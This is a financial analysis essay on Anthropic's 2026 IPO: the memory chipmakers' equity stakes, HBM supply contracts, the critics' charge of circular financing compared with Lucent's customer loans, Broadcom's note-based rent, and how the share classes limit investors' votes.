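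Anthropic published 33 exhibits with the prospectus, including a chip lease and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the kinds of contract among them, and none is a memory supply agreement. American rules generally require companies to file contracts on which their business substantially depends. The missing agreement is only weak evidence that Anthropic has no such contract for memory, because the list also lacks the main cloud contracts, some of which are worth over $100 billion.

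### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's own obligations are much firmer than anything the chipmakers are known to have promised. Global Data Center Hub counts $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchases at the end of June, $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and about $245 billion of obligations added afterwards. The total of about $832 billion is only a guide because the categories partly overlap, but it is close to the roughly $800 billion given in Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and in Downing.

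Lower totals mostly leave something out. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion of future leases. Forlini added $125–150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028–2031 to that figure, for a total of $542–567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion with chip leases. The total also depends on the date of the count. On 4 November, Yu (2026), in *Claude's growth surges, but US$895 billion compute burden clouds Anthropic IPO*, put the burden at $895 billion.

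Anthropic owes much of this money regardless of how much of the capacity it uses. If an HBM shortage delayed a partner's machines, Anthropic's protection would depend on whether its contract let it stop paying until they arrived and whether the partner owed it compensation. Those terms could be worth more to Anthropic than any arrangement with a memory maker, since most of its memory comes through these contracts.

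### Direct buying and the price of memory

Buying memory directly may also raise its price. 조 (2026) argues in *앤스로픽 메모리 '직거래'…삼성·하이닉스 가격 협상력 ↑* that Anthropic's move to buy directly gives Samsung and SK hynix more bargaining power. When Google buys HBM for TPUs that Anthropic will use, it negotiates for both companies. If Anthropic negotiates separately, the chipmakers have one more bidder for the same limited output, and each bidder is smaller.

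The effect was probably slight in 2026. Anthropic needs about 7 or 8% of the HBM market's supply, so buying a tenth of its HBM directly would account for less than 1% of the market. 전's industry source also saw little effect on existing long-term contracts. Total orders may even fall if Anthropic's direct order replaces one of several reservations that cloud companies would have made for the same project.

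Expensive memory raises Anthropic's costs whether it buys servers or rents them. Demand for scarce memory chips has quickly raised the price of Nvidia's servers, according to The Information's *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable*, and companies that rent out those servers will try to recover the cost from their customers.

### Ways to hold a supplier to its promise

Suppose a chipmaker has agreed to sell Anthropic $1 billion of HBM, and a rival buyer offers 20% more. The chipmaker could earn another $200 million, almost all of it profit, by breaking its promise. The table compares what it would risk.

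| Arrangement | What Anthropic gives | What the chipmaker risks by selling to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without fixed volumes | a forecast of its needs | goodwill and future orders |
| Agreement with fixed volumes | a promise to buy | damages, or a court order to deliver |
| Prepayment | cash in advance | damages and the return of the deposit |
| Funding a production line | billions of dollars, years ahead | a claim on the line's equipment or output |
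| Selling shares to the chipmaker | part of the company | a fall in the value of those shares |

A plain contract can protect a buyer well. Under American commercial law, a buyer whose supplier fails to deliver can usually buy a substitute and recover the extra cost. If Anthropic had to pay the rival's price elsewhere, the chipmaker would owe it $200 million and gain nothing from the breach. In a shortage, however, there may be no substitute to buy. A court can sometimes order a supplier to deliver scarce goods, but a lawsuit may last longer than a generation of accelerators, and supply contracts often cap damages.

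Flexible prices, like those in SK hynix's long-term agreements, give a supplier less reason to break a contract. If the contract price has already risen by 15%, a rival buyer offering 20% over the original price is offering only 5 percentage points more. The buyer pays more but is more likely to get its memory. This stops helping when the market price rises above the contract's price range, which tends to happen when supply is tightest.

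Prepayment mainly protects the chipmaker, which keeps the deposit if the customer cancels. It helps the customer indirectly, because the chipmaker can use the cash to expand. In 2005 Apple prepaid $1.25 billion to five makers of NAND flash, including Samsung, Micron and Hynix (now SK hynix), for supplies through 2010. A prepaid contract also needs a penalty for failing to deliver, because otherwise the chipmaker can return the deposit and sell to someone else, and the customer will have lent it money without securing any memory.

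Anthropic could afford a large deposit. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Micron's customers backed 26 long-term agreements with a total of $32 billion, or about $1.2 billion each on average, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's cash. Anthropic evidently didn't need the chipmakers' money, so it probably sold them shares for the relationships. It could have strengthened those relationships with cash deposits instead of shares, or with both, but neither Anthropic nor the chipmakers have disclosed any deposits.

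A customer can fund a production line by paying for some of the equipment in return for a right to the line's output. This gives a stronger claim than a deposit, especially if the customer owns the equipment. Anthropic's computing deals imply about 280 petabytes of HBM a year. If each wafer of HBM chips yields 900 GB, that takes about 26,000 wafers a month. At roughly $200,000 of investment per wafer of monthly capacity, the line would cost $5.2 billion, less than one year's supply of the HBM would cost at TrendForce's 2027 prices. The obstacle is time rather than money, because a new factory takes more than three years. The line would probably start production after the worst of the shortage, when Anthropic might no longer need it.

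The chipmakers' shares in Anthropic do not give it a claim on their memory. Customers that use equity to secure supply usually buy part of the supplier. In 2003 Intel paid $450 million for rights to Micron shares, and Micron accepted targets for making a new type of DRAM and expanding its capacity. Micron could owe Intel up to $135 million if it missed those targets and its share price had fallen. Anthropic instead sold its own shares, which gives it no vote at any chipmaker, and no one has disclosed similar targets for the chipmakers to meet.

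An investment in a customer can include conditions. Rijo reports that some of the money Amazon promised Anthropic depends on milestones measured in computing capacity, and that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The numbers in the exhibits are blacked out, but the exhibits show that Anthropic and its suppliers know how to attach detailed conditions to investments. If Samsung, SK hynix or Micron accepted a delivery condition in return for its shares, the stake would be much better evidence of secure supply.

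### OpenAI's letters of intent

Samsung and SK hynix signed letters of intent with OpenAI for the Stargate data centres in October 2025, though OpenAI is not reported to have sold either company a stake. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the leaders of both groups and South Korea's president in Seoul for the signing. OpenAI's upper target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month was around 40% of the world's production capacity at the time.

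That target of 900,000 wafers a month can't have been an ordinary order. At 900 GB per wafer, it would yield about 810 petabytes of HBM a month, enough for more than eight gigawatts of current accelerators. Stargate's announced goal was ten gigawatts, so the chipmakers could have supplied all its HBM in about five weeks. Ordinary DRAM and newer accelerators would take more wafers, and OpenAI had other plans beyond Stargate, but the target would still be very high for a continuing monthly requirement. It makes more sense as an upper limit intended to persuade the chipmakers to expand.

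A letter of intent normally records a plan and leaves the binding terms for later. It is unclear how far OpenAI got with those terms. Nine months after the letters, 김 still described OpenAI's direct role in buying memory as beginning, and in November 2026 전's source said direct deals by AI companies remained small. Memory for Stargate may be arriving inside accelerators that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom supply. OpenAI could also be one of the 14 customers with long-term agreements with SK hynix, which described them only as major customers, including global cloud companies.

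The letters did not stop Samsung and SK hynix from buying shares in OpenAI's main rival seven months later. OpenAI's experience shows that a large enough customer can meet the heads of both companies and get a public promise of cooperation without selling them shares. That promise does not show whether OpenAI got the memory, but selling the companies a stake would not have made OpenAI's target a binding order.

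### What the shares might add

Equity is most likely to help Anthropic in decisions that a contract doesn't cover. If a new generation of HBM yields 10% fewer good stacks than a chipmaker expected, the chipmaker has to decide which customers will wait, and their contract prices may all be similar. Chipmakers also decide who receives the first samples and whose technical problem their engineers tackle first. When customers would pay about the same, owning part of one may tip the decision in its favor.

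Shared ownership may also make both sides more open. A chipmaker with Anthropic shares gains if Anthropic uses memory well, even if Anthropic then buys less of it. Anthropic's executives might therefore trust the chipmaker with earlier and more honest forecasts. Events in 2026 fit this argument. Micron announced a supply agreement less than four weeks after the funding round, and Anthropic's chief executive appeared on stage with SK Group's chairman in July. But the companies may have negotiated the investments and the supply together, in which case the investments did not lead to the supply.

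The three chipmakers have also signed 50 long-term agreements between them, counting a customer once for each chipmaker it signed with. Nothing suggests that most of these customers sold shares to get their agreements. A customer can get a long-term contract in a shortage without offering equity if it accepts the price and the obligation to buy.

A small stake also gives a chipmaker little incentive to favor Anthropic when a rival offers much more money. In the earlier example, a rival offers an extra $200 million for $1 billion of HBM. Suppose the chipmaker owns 0.5% of Anthropic. At the middle of TrendForce's price range for 2027, the order contains about 1.2 million stacks, or nearly 30 petabytes, enough for about 0.3 gigawatts. The Information's total of $517 billion for 14.8 gigawatts is about $7 billion per gigawatt per year if spread over five years. Anthropic earns a little over two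 dollars for each dollar it spends on computing, so a six-month delay to 0.3 gigawatts would reduce its revenue by about $2.1 billion.

loss on the stake ≈ 0.5% × $2.1 billion ≈ $10 million

Even with a 5% stake, far more than any of the three could have bought in May, the chipmaker would lose only about $105 million and gain 20 times that. The loss is a high estimate, because it treats all of Anthropic's lost revenue as lost value and subtracts no saved costs.

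Investors might react more strongly than that. At the May valuation, a fall of about 4% in Anthropic's share price would reduce the value of a 0.5% stake by about $200 million and cancel the gain. Share prices can easily move that much on bad news. But the chipmaker would have the extra revenue in cash, while the loss on the shares would be on paper and might reverse once the memory arrived. The sales managers who allocate HBM are also more likely to have targets for revenue and profit than for the value of an investment.

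A stake may also be temporary. Anthropic's Class N stock, which carries no ordinary voting rights, belongs mainly to strategic business partners. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally convert to ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If the chipmakers hold this class, as seems likely, they can eventually sell their shares unless another agreement prevents it. They would then lose whatever incentive the shares gave them.

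A stake probably gives Anthropic a slight advantage over otherwise equal customers, and perhaps better information about what the chipmakers can deliver. It is a poor substitute for a contract with fixed volumes, a deposit and a penalty for late delivery. Anthropic may have obtained all three from Micron, whose other long-term agreements include deposits and an obligation to buy, but the published terms don't show whether it did.

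### Terms that would settle the question

To know how safe Anthropic's memory supply is, an outsider would need to see these parts of its agreements with the chipmakers:

- Volume. A fixed number of gigabytes each quarter gives Anthropic a claim. A promise to support its growth gives it almost none.
- Product and generation. A contract for HBM3E may be of little use once Anthropic's partners have moved to HBM4, so the agreement should say whether Anthropic can switch, and at what price.
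- Delivery. Anthropic needs the right to send memory to Broadcom, a server manufacturer or another partner, and that partner has to be willing to use it.
- Allocation in a shortage. The chipmaker might cut every customer by the same percentage, serve long-term customers first, or decide for itself.
- Price. If the agreed maximum is far below the market, the chipmaker has more reason to break the contract.
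- Compensation. A fixed payment for each late stack is easier to enforce than a claim for lost business. Any cap on it shows how much a rival would have to offer to make a breach worthwhile.
- Deposits. It matters whether the chipmaker can escape its obligation by returning the money.
- The shares. The agreement might forbid the chipmaker to sell them for some years, or link the purchase to deliveries. It should also say whether Anthropic keeps its supply if the chipmaker sells.

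## How large the stakes are and whether the money is circular

A stake can influence a chipmaker only in proportion to the stake's size, and by late November 2026 the press had only rough figures. Three days after the announcement, Kim (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix to Invest Trillions of Won in Anthropic* that Samsung had invested several trillion won, the most of the three chipmakers. Lee wrote after the listing that the Samsung and SK hynix investments were reportedly worth billions of dollars each.

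The two reports are consistent once the won are converted to dollars. In late June, Argus Media converted Samsung's spending plans at about 1,640 won to the dollar, a rate that makes 3 trillion won about $1.8 billion. Series H shares bought for that sum would have been worth about $3 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading.

SK Telecom, SK hynix's sister company, valued its Anthropic shares at 3.505 trillion won at the end of June, according to its half-year filing, cited in *앤트로픽 상장 앞둔 SKT...지분 매각·AI 투자 재원에 달린 셈법* (전, 2026). *삼성전자, 상반기 R&D·시설투자 55조 '역대 최대'…폰 메모리값은 3배로* (박, 2026) covers research, factories and executives' pay from Samsung's half-year filing but gives no value for Samsung's Anthropic shares.

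The chipmakers may hold the shares through other companies, which would make the holdings harder to find in their accounts. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page from a marketplace for private shares, lists the investors as Samsung Venture Investment Corporation, Micron Ventures and SK hynix itself. 박 (2026) reports in *SKT, 하이닉스 美 투자법인 지분 취득…4년간 7000억원 출자* that SK hynix created an American company for AI investments in January with $10 billion. SK Telecom agreed in June to put 738.4 billion won into that company. Neither source connects the company with the Anthropic shares, though they would suit its purpose.

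The table shows the size of a stake for four possible investments, assuming the chipmakers paid the main Series H price. Share counts reflect Anthropic's ten-for-one split in September.

| Sum invested | Share of Anthropic at $965 billion | Shares after the split | Value at first-day close |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.10% | 17 million | $1.65 billion |
| $2 billion | 0.21% | 34 million | $3.30 billion |
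| $3 billion | 0.31% | 51 million | $4.95 billion |
| $5 billion | 0.52% | 85 million | $8.25 billion |

Any of these sums is small for Samsung. A stake of 3 trillion won is 2.8% of its third-quarter operating profit, or less than three days of that profit. Its dividend for the same quarter was 30 trillion won (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics' Q3 dividend jumps 12-fold, investors remain disappointed*). SK hynix would have needed slightly longer to earn 3 trillion won, and $1 billion would be under 2% of Micron's latest quarterly revenue.

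### The listing and the return so far

Forge gives the main Series H price as $589.01 a share, or $58.90 after the split. About $5.5 billion of the $65 billion bought shares at lower pre-split prices of $50.48 or $20.93. Amazon had paid $50.48 for some of its shares in November 2024, so the cheaper shares probably came from older convertible notes held by cloud companies. The chipmakers were new investors and presumably paid full price.

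Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), above the $70 to $78 range it had offered investors (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*). The shares began trading the next day and closed at $97.17, up 17.1% (유, 2026, *앤트로픽 상장에 투자자도 '잭팟'···SKT 지분 5조원, 아마존·구글은 479조원*). At that price, an investor who had paid $58.90 a share in May had gained 65% in under six months.

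Korean investors gained less in their own currency because the won strengthened sharply over the summer. Nam's October article used about 1,330 won to the dollar. SK Telecom's holding roughly illustrates the effect, rising 43% from 3.505 trillion won at the end of June to about 5 trillion at the first day's close.

SK Telecom also shows how much more the early investors made. It put about $200 million into Anthropic from 2023 onwards, Lee reports, and ended up with 38.6 million shares worth $3.75 billion. A chipmaker would have had to spend $2.3 billion in May for the same number of shares. Part of SK Telecom's money went into the Series H, although Anthropic did not name the company among the investors. Its chief executive said the company got the chance because it had invested early, according to 안 (2026) in *SKT, 美 앤트로픽 추가 투자…"전략적 협력 이어갈 것"*.

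These gains are unrealized until the chipmakers sell. Shareholders who invested before a listing usually agree not to sell for about 180 days, which here would mean until mid-May 2027. If the chipmakers hold Class N stock, the listed price is a good guide to its value, because Class N and Class A holders have the same rights apart from voting and conversion, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A holder of 51 million shares could probably sell them gradually without moving the price much, since Anthropic and a few existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares in the listing, more than 20 times as many (Anthropic, 2026).

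The listing did take away one protection. According to Forge, the Series H shares gave holders the right to recover their purchase price before ordinary shareholders received anything if someone bought Anthropic or it closed down. Preferred shares like these normally convert into ordinary stock when a company lists, so the chipmakers no longer have priority over other shareholders.

Samsung SDS, a Samsung affiliate, and Micron both invested in Anthropic after the Series H. Samsung SDS, which is rolling out Claude at Samsung, bought about 89 billion won (roughly $67 million) of Anthropic shares just before the listing, as 서 (2026) reports in *삼성SDS, 앤스로픽 주주 됐다…890억 지분 확보*. That is about 3% of a stake of 3 trillion won. The purchase matters more as a sign of closer ties than as an investment. Micron's further investment alongside the listing was presumably part of the private share sale that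 Anthropic closed on 20 November.

### The ASML precedent

Korean reporters often compare Samsung's stake in Anthropic to its 2012 investment in ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits on wafers. Samsung bought about 700 billion won of ASML shares and later sold them in stages for roughly eight times as much, Kim writes. Intel and TSMC invested at the same time, and all three helped pay to develop a new generation of ASML machines that they needed.

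However, ASML was Samsung's supplier, and Samsung's money helped it build something Samsung wanted to buy. Anthropic is in effect Samsung's customer, so the stake helps it afford what Samsung already sells, which is the arrangement critics of circular financing object to.

One large success is also a poor sample. Samsung lost money on a less-cited investment in Sharp, the Japanese electronics company. It paid about 10 billion yen for 3% of Sharp in 2013, partly to secure a supply of display panels, and sold the shares in 2016 for much less.

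### The critics' case

Two American investors attacked circular financing in November 2025. Jim Chanos, who had bet against the energy company Enron before it collapsed, said that Nvidia was putting money into loss-making companies so that they would order its chips. Michael Burry, who had bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, wrote that almost all customers in AI were "funded by their dealers". The argument extends easily to the memory makers, although neither man was talking about them and they had not yet invested in Anthropic.

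Samsung buys Anthropic shares. Anthropic pays Amazon and Google for computing, and they buy servers containing Samsung's memory. Samsung's affiliates then pay Anthropic for Claude. Korean business coverage presents this as a strategy. *앤트로픽에 투자하고 HBM 팔고 클로드 심는다···K기업의 AI 삼각 포석* (신, 2026) describes Korean companies investing in Anthropic, selling it HBM and installing Claude. A critic would add that every company in the loop can report growth while much of the money circulates among them.

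The orders may also be less secure than they look. Anthropic has promised to buy computing for years ahead based on its own growth forecast. Cloud companies count those promises as future revenue and build data centres to match, while chipmakers sign long-term agreements with the cloud companies and plan factories. SK hynix can then describe its memory as nearly sold out through 2029. The orders are real, but many of them depend on the same forecast, and if Anthropic has misjudged demand, several companies will lose orders at the same time.

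Investing in a customer makes a chipmaker more exposed to a fall in AI spending. If spending falls, a chipmaker that owns Anthropic shares loses part of its investment as well as orders. This argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest or even unusually optimistic.

The amount of money that would return to an investor can be estimated. Suppose Samsung invested $3 billion and Anthropic spent all of it on rented computing. TrendForce expects memory and storage to take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. If the cloud companies put the full $3 billion into capital spending in that proportion, $1.4 billion would go to memory and storage, and Samsung, with 38% of the DRAM market, would receive about $0.5 billion.

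money returned ≈ $3 billion × 0.47 × 0.38 ≈ $0.5 billion

At most about 18 cents of each dollar comes back to Samsung. The true figure is lower, because cloud companies also pay for electricity and staff and keep a profit. All three chipmakers together would get back around 41 cents. The money is therefore only partly circular, though it will become more circular if memory takes 68% of capital spending in 2027, as TrendForce forecasts.

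### How lending to telecom companies failed

Chanos compared Nvidia with Lucent, an American telephone equipment maker that lent heavily to its customers in the late 1990s. Many of the new telephone and internet companies then laying networks across the United States had little revenue. Lucent, Nortel and Cisco competed to supply them, and a supplier that offered credit was more likely to win the order.

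In the simplest case, Lucent lent a customer $100 million and the customer spent it on Lucent switches. Lucent immediately recorded $100 million of revenue and listed the loan as an asset, although no cash had come in from outside. The sale still supported Lucent's share price, and the customer could point to its growing network when asking investors for more money.

By 2000 Lucent had promised or guaranteed about $8.1 billion of customer financing, around a quarter of its annual revenue. The customers needed to keep raising money until their networks paid for themselves, but in 2000 investors stopped funding them. Winstar, one of the best-known borrowers, sold wireless internet connections to offices. In 1998 Lucent had agreed to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's expansion. In April 2001 Lucent refused a further advance and Winstar filed for bankruptcy.

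Dozens of young telecom companies failed in those years. Lucent lost the loans and the future orders, and the bankrupt companies' nearly new equipment came onto the market at a fraction of its original price. Lucent's revenue fell to $21.3 billion in the 2001 financial year and $12.3 billion the year after. Its shares fell from above $80 in late 1999 to below $1.

Unlike Lucent's loans, the chipmakers' investments in Anthropic are equity, which Anthropic does not have to repay, so a bad year can't push it into default on that money. The sums are also far smaller. A 3 trillion won stake is 0.4% of the about 780 trillion won Samsung takes in per year at its third-quarter pace.

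The suppliers' motives also differ. Lucent lent money to win orders it might otherwise have lost to Nortel, whereas SK hynix had no need to pay for demand because HBM was so scarce in 2026. Investors' enthusiasm for AI may well have created some of that demand, but that concern applies to AI investment generally, of which the chipmakers' stakes are a tiny part.

### Who paid for the round and who pays for computing

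Most of the Series H money came from investors that don't supply Anthropic. Cloud companies provided $15 billion of the $65 billion. If the three chipmakers together contributed $6 billion, suppliers provided $21 billion, or 32%. If they contributed $12 billion, the suppliers' portion would be 42%. Anthropic itself then raised far more in the listing, selling 1.103 billion shares at $83 for $91.6 billion before fees.

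Nvidia made a similar defense when Chanos and Burry criticized it, telling analysts that it did not depend on lending to customers and that the companies it invested in raised most of their money elsewhere. This is a good answer to the charge that suppliers are inventing their own sales, but a weaker one to the worry about demand, because pension funds and stock market investors can misjudge AI as easily as Samsung can.

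Customers' payments are better evidence. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice its compute bill. According to Mowshowitz, revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. He also puts cash flow for the first half at a positive $3.9 billion, whereas Winstar never came close to covering its costs. Anthropic is well ahead of the schedule Fortune (2026) reported in May, when the company expected positive cash flow by 2028, a target it had already postponed once as computing costs rose.

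Some of this revenue is circular, such as what Samsung pays for its rollout of Claude, but that is probably only about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Start-ups that buy Claude with venture capital are probably a larger weakness, since they would spend less if they couldn't raise more money. The published figures don't separate these start-ups from other customers, such as banks and manufacturers.

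Anthropic's main difficulty is growing fast enough to meet its commitments. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total $67 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, that it owes in the 12 months from October 2026, and it must also pay its employees. The $131 billion in cash that Mowshowitz counted, together with the proceeds of the listing, could fill that gap for years. But the commitments are sized for a much larger company than Anthropic was in 2026, and Mowshowitz considered even its 45% growth in a single quarter disappointing.

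### Larger ties with other suppliers

Concerns about circular financing at Anthropic apply most to the cloud companies and Broadcom. The table compares the larger suppliers' funding of Anthropic with Anthropic's minimum purchases from them, where Anthropic has disclosed those minimums. The chipmakers' total is an assumption.

| Supplier | Funding for Anthropic | Minimum purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | up to $33 billion | $110.0 billion |
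| Google | includes $30 billion that it can tie to revenue targets | $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft | up to $5 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Nvidia | up to $10 billion | |
| Broadcom | up to $42 billion of credit | |
| The three chipmakers | perhaps $6 billion | |

The Amazon total comes from *Anthropic's S-1* by Augment, which holds Anthropic shares. It includes money that depends on milestones, so Amazon has not paid all of it. Nvidia and Microsoft announced their investments in November 2025, in the same statement as Anthropic's promise to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. This is one of the clearest examples of circular investment. Anthropic also agreed to use Nvidia's hardware.

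Amazon's funding is equal to 30% of what Anthropic must buy from it. The chipmakers' funding is harder to compare with Anthropic's memory purchases because Anthropic mostly buys memory through other companies. At TrendForce's 2027 prices, the HBM for Claude would cost $6.7 billion to $12.3 billion a year, so $6 billion from the chipmakers would pay for six to 11 months of it. Their stakes are small relative to their profits but not trivial relative to their sales to Anthropic.

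Cloud companies also gain from the loop in a way that hardly affects the chipmakers. When Anthropic's share price rises, its shareholders can record the increase as profit. Amazon's quarterly filing, quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, lists a gain of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic shares for the second quarter of 2026. Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic that quarter. Augment cites a Fortune report that such gains made up roughly half of Amazon's and Google's recent AI profits. Outside firms led the Series H, so Amazon did not set the price alone, but it would be a mistake for investors to treat these gains as income from selling computing.

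The same rise led Anthropic to record a loss of about $80 billion because, as Mowshowitz explains, it had to revalue notes that holders could exchange for shares. The cheap Series H shares on Forge's list fit this explanation, since their buyers paid $5.5 billion for shares worth about $96 billion at the round's main price. Neither Amazon's gain nor Anthropic's loss involved cash.

A chipmaker that invested $3 billion would have gained just under $2 billion by the first day's close. By comparison, Samsung earned about $80 billion in operating profit in the third quarter, and operating profit normally excludes gains on shares.

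Broadcom's arrangement is the closest to Lucent's. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for leased equipment, Rijo reports. Anthropic can't draw the money as cash. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period", and each quarter's interest joins the debt. After five years, $1 billion of rent paid this way at 9% has grown to a debt of $1.56 billion:

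$1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)^20 ≈ $1.56 billion

Broadcom supplies the machines and lends Anthropic the rent, much as Lucent financed its own customers. The financing equals about two-thirds of Broadcom's revenue in its 2025 financial year, a larger share than Lucent ever promised, although Anthropic will draw it over several years. Paying rent in notes uses no cash, so it makes Anthropic's cash flow look healthier than its business is.

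There are reasons to think this will end better than Winstar did. A 9% rate is expensive for a company with over $130 billion in the bank, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to repay early if the terms allow it. It also signed the agreement two months before the Series H, when it had much less money.

The memory makers benefit from this credit without extending any. If Broadcom buys the HBM for the leased machines, it pays Samsung or SK hynix on ordinary terms and then accepts debt notes from Anthropic. The memory maker gets its cash within months, and Broadcom bears the risk that Anthropic won't pay.

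### What a chipmaker would lose if growth stalled

If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing in 2027 and its share price fell 60% from the first day's close, to about $39, a chipmaker that invested $3 billion would hold shares worth $2 billion. That would be $3 billion less than the shares were worth in November, but only $1 billion less than the chipmaker paid. Even if the shares became worthless, the $3 billion loss would be less than 4% of Samsung's operating profit for the third quarter of 2026.

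Orders would take longer to fall. Anthropic would still owe its cloud partners their minimum payments, and the chipmakers would already have sold most of their memory for 2027, so the cuts would come in later deliveries. At the midpoint of TrendForce's price range, the HBM for Claude costs $9.5 billion a year. If one chipmaker supplied 40% of it and Anthropic's partners halved their orders, that chipmaker would lose $1.9 billion of revenue a year.

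Whether a memory maker lost anything from a stall at Anthropic would depend on demand from other customers. If they were still short of memory, it could sell them the same standard HBM, perhaps at the same price. If Anthropic stalled because its customers had moved to OpenAI or Google, the memory makers would lose very little, since the same memory would run a different model.

The dangerous case is that Anthropic stalls because businesses everywhere have stopped buying more AI. Cloud companies would then cut their budgets, and memory prices would fall for every customer. The table compares the losses, assuming DRAM prices fall 30% from third-quarter levels and the amount sold doesn't change. That fall would be mild compared with those of 2018 and 2019.

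| Loss | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole of a $3 billion stake, once | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| 30% lower DRAM prices, per year | $87 billion | $66 billion | $48 billion |

Profit would fall by almost as much as revenue, because the chips would cost as much to make as before. Long-term contracts would reduce the loss, but Samsung's annual loss from cheaper memory would still be 29 times its loss on the shares.

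The critics are therefore right that the value of the chipmakers' Anthropic shares and their memory orders would fall together, but the shares add very little to the risk they already run by selling memory. Lucent's loans, by contrast, were large enough to do serious damage on their own. The shares are still an odd use of spare cash, because they don't protect a memory maker against a slump in AI.

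## Whether the stakes bring influence or harm competition

Shareholders can usually vote for directors, and a large shareholder may get a board seat or see unpublished accounts. The chipmakers' investments might therefore give suppliers a say in how Anthropic runs its business. A separate worry is that the three companies, which dominate the memory market, might use their shared investment in ways that hurt Anthropic's rivals or the chipmakers' own customers.

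### Who votes at Anthropic

The amended prospectus that Anthropic filed on 17 November 2026 describes five classes of stock, only two of which count in a general shareholder vote.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public and ordinary investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared | yes |
| F | a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | no |
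| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects a majority of directors | no |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | certain limited matters | no |
| N | mainly strategic business partners | none, unless the law requires one | yes |

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), and the trust fills the other four. Anthropic set up the trust to balance profit against the company's public mission. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors. An investor who bought every Class A share still could not elect a single director against the founders' wishes. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that gives outside investors no more power.

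Micron paid $1 billion for 12,048,192 Class N shares in the November private sale alongside the listing, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Those shares are 0.09% of the total outstanding, on top of whatever Micron bought in May. Samsung and SK hynix did not take part in the November sale, and Anthropic has not said which class any of the May shares became. All three chipmakers' May shares probably became Class N, because Anthropic called the companies "strategic infrastructure partners" and says that strategic partners are the main holders of that class.

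It would make little difference if the May shares had become Class A instead. Amazon, Google and the buyers in the November sale own about 3.9 billion Class N shares between them, which leaves at most 9.3 billion Class A shares out of the 13.2 billion outstanding. A chipmaker that invested $3 billion in May would have 51 million of them:

share of the general vote ≈ 49.9% × 51 million / 9.3 billion ≈ 0.3%

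The law sometimes gives non-voting stock a vote. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a class normally votes separately on a charter change that would take away its rights. Amazon and Google would decide such a vote, since they own about 95% of the Class N shares whose holders are known.

Class N shares generally gain votes only when sold, so a chipmaker can't use those votes itself. Threatening to sell would also give it little leverage over Anthropic. Micron's November shares, for example, equal about 1% of what investors bought in the public offering.

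### Board seats and private information

No chipmaker is known to have a seat or an observer on Anthropic's board. In October, the blogger loops (2026) counted six directors and one vacancy in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. None of the six came from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron, and the trust had the right to fill the vacant seat. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock elected one director. If the chipmakers' Series H shares carried votes, they had a very small say in who held that seat from May to November.

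The chipmakers are unlikely to have hidden board rights. US court documents showed in 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer. A chipmaker with a stake well under 1% had much less bargaining power than Google.

Samsung and SK hynix also had a legal reason not to ask for influence over Anthropic. The US government can review even a small foreign investment in a company that develops critical technology if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to unpublished technical information, or a part in important decisions about the technology. A purely financial stake usually avoids that review. Micron is an American company, so the review did not apply to it.

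Rights to information are harder to rule out. Rijo lists an investors' rights agreement among the exhibits to the October prospectus. Such agreements usually entitle larger investors in a private company to regular financial statements until the company lists. If their investments were large enough to qualify, the chipmakers may have had access to Anthropic's accounts for a few months before the public did. Since the listing, American rules have generally barred Anthropic from giving important information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential.

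Micron probably learns more about Anthropic as a supplier than as a shareholder. Its engineers may need details about Claude for the companies' joint work, including details that no shareholder report contains. A confidentiality agreement presumably limits what Micron can do with those details, though neither company has published one.

### Influence through a scarce part

A company that sells something scarce can make demands without owning any shares. Anthropic needs HBM from three suppliers that have promised most of their 2027 output. *Anthropic seeks SK Hynix supply for AI chips, SK chair says* (Chang, 2026) reports that Anthropic approached SK hynix for help with its own chips.

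Suppose one chipmaker supplies 40% of the HBM for Claude and withholds it for three months. At 280 petabytes a year, Anthropic's partners would lose 28 petabytes, enough for about 0.3 gigawatts of accelerators. If a gigawatt brings Anthropic about $14 billion of revenue a year, twice its estimated cost, Anthropic would lose about $1 billion of revenue for each quarter without those accelerators. That is 6% of its third-quarter revenue, enough that its managers would listen to the chipmaker.

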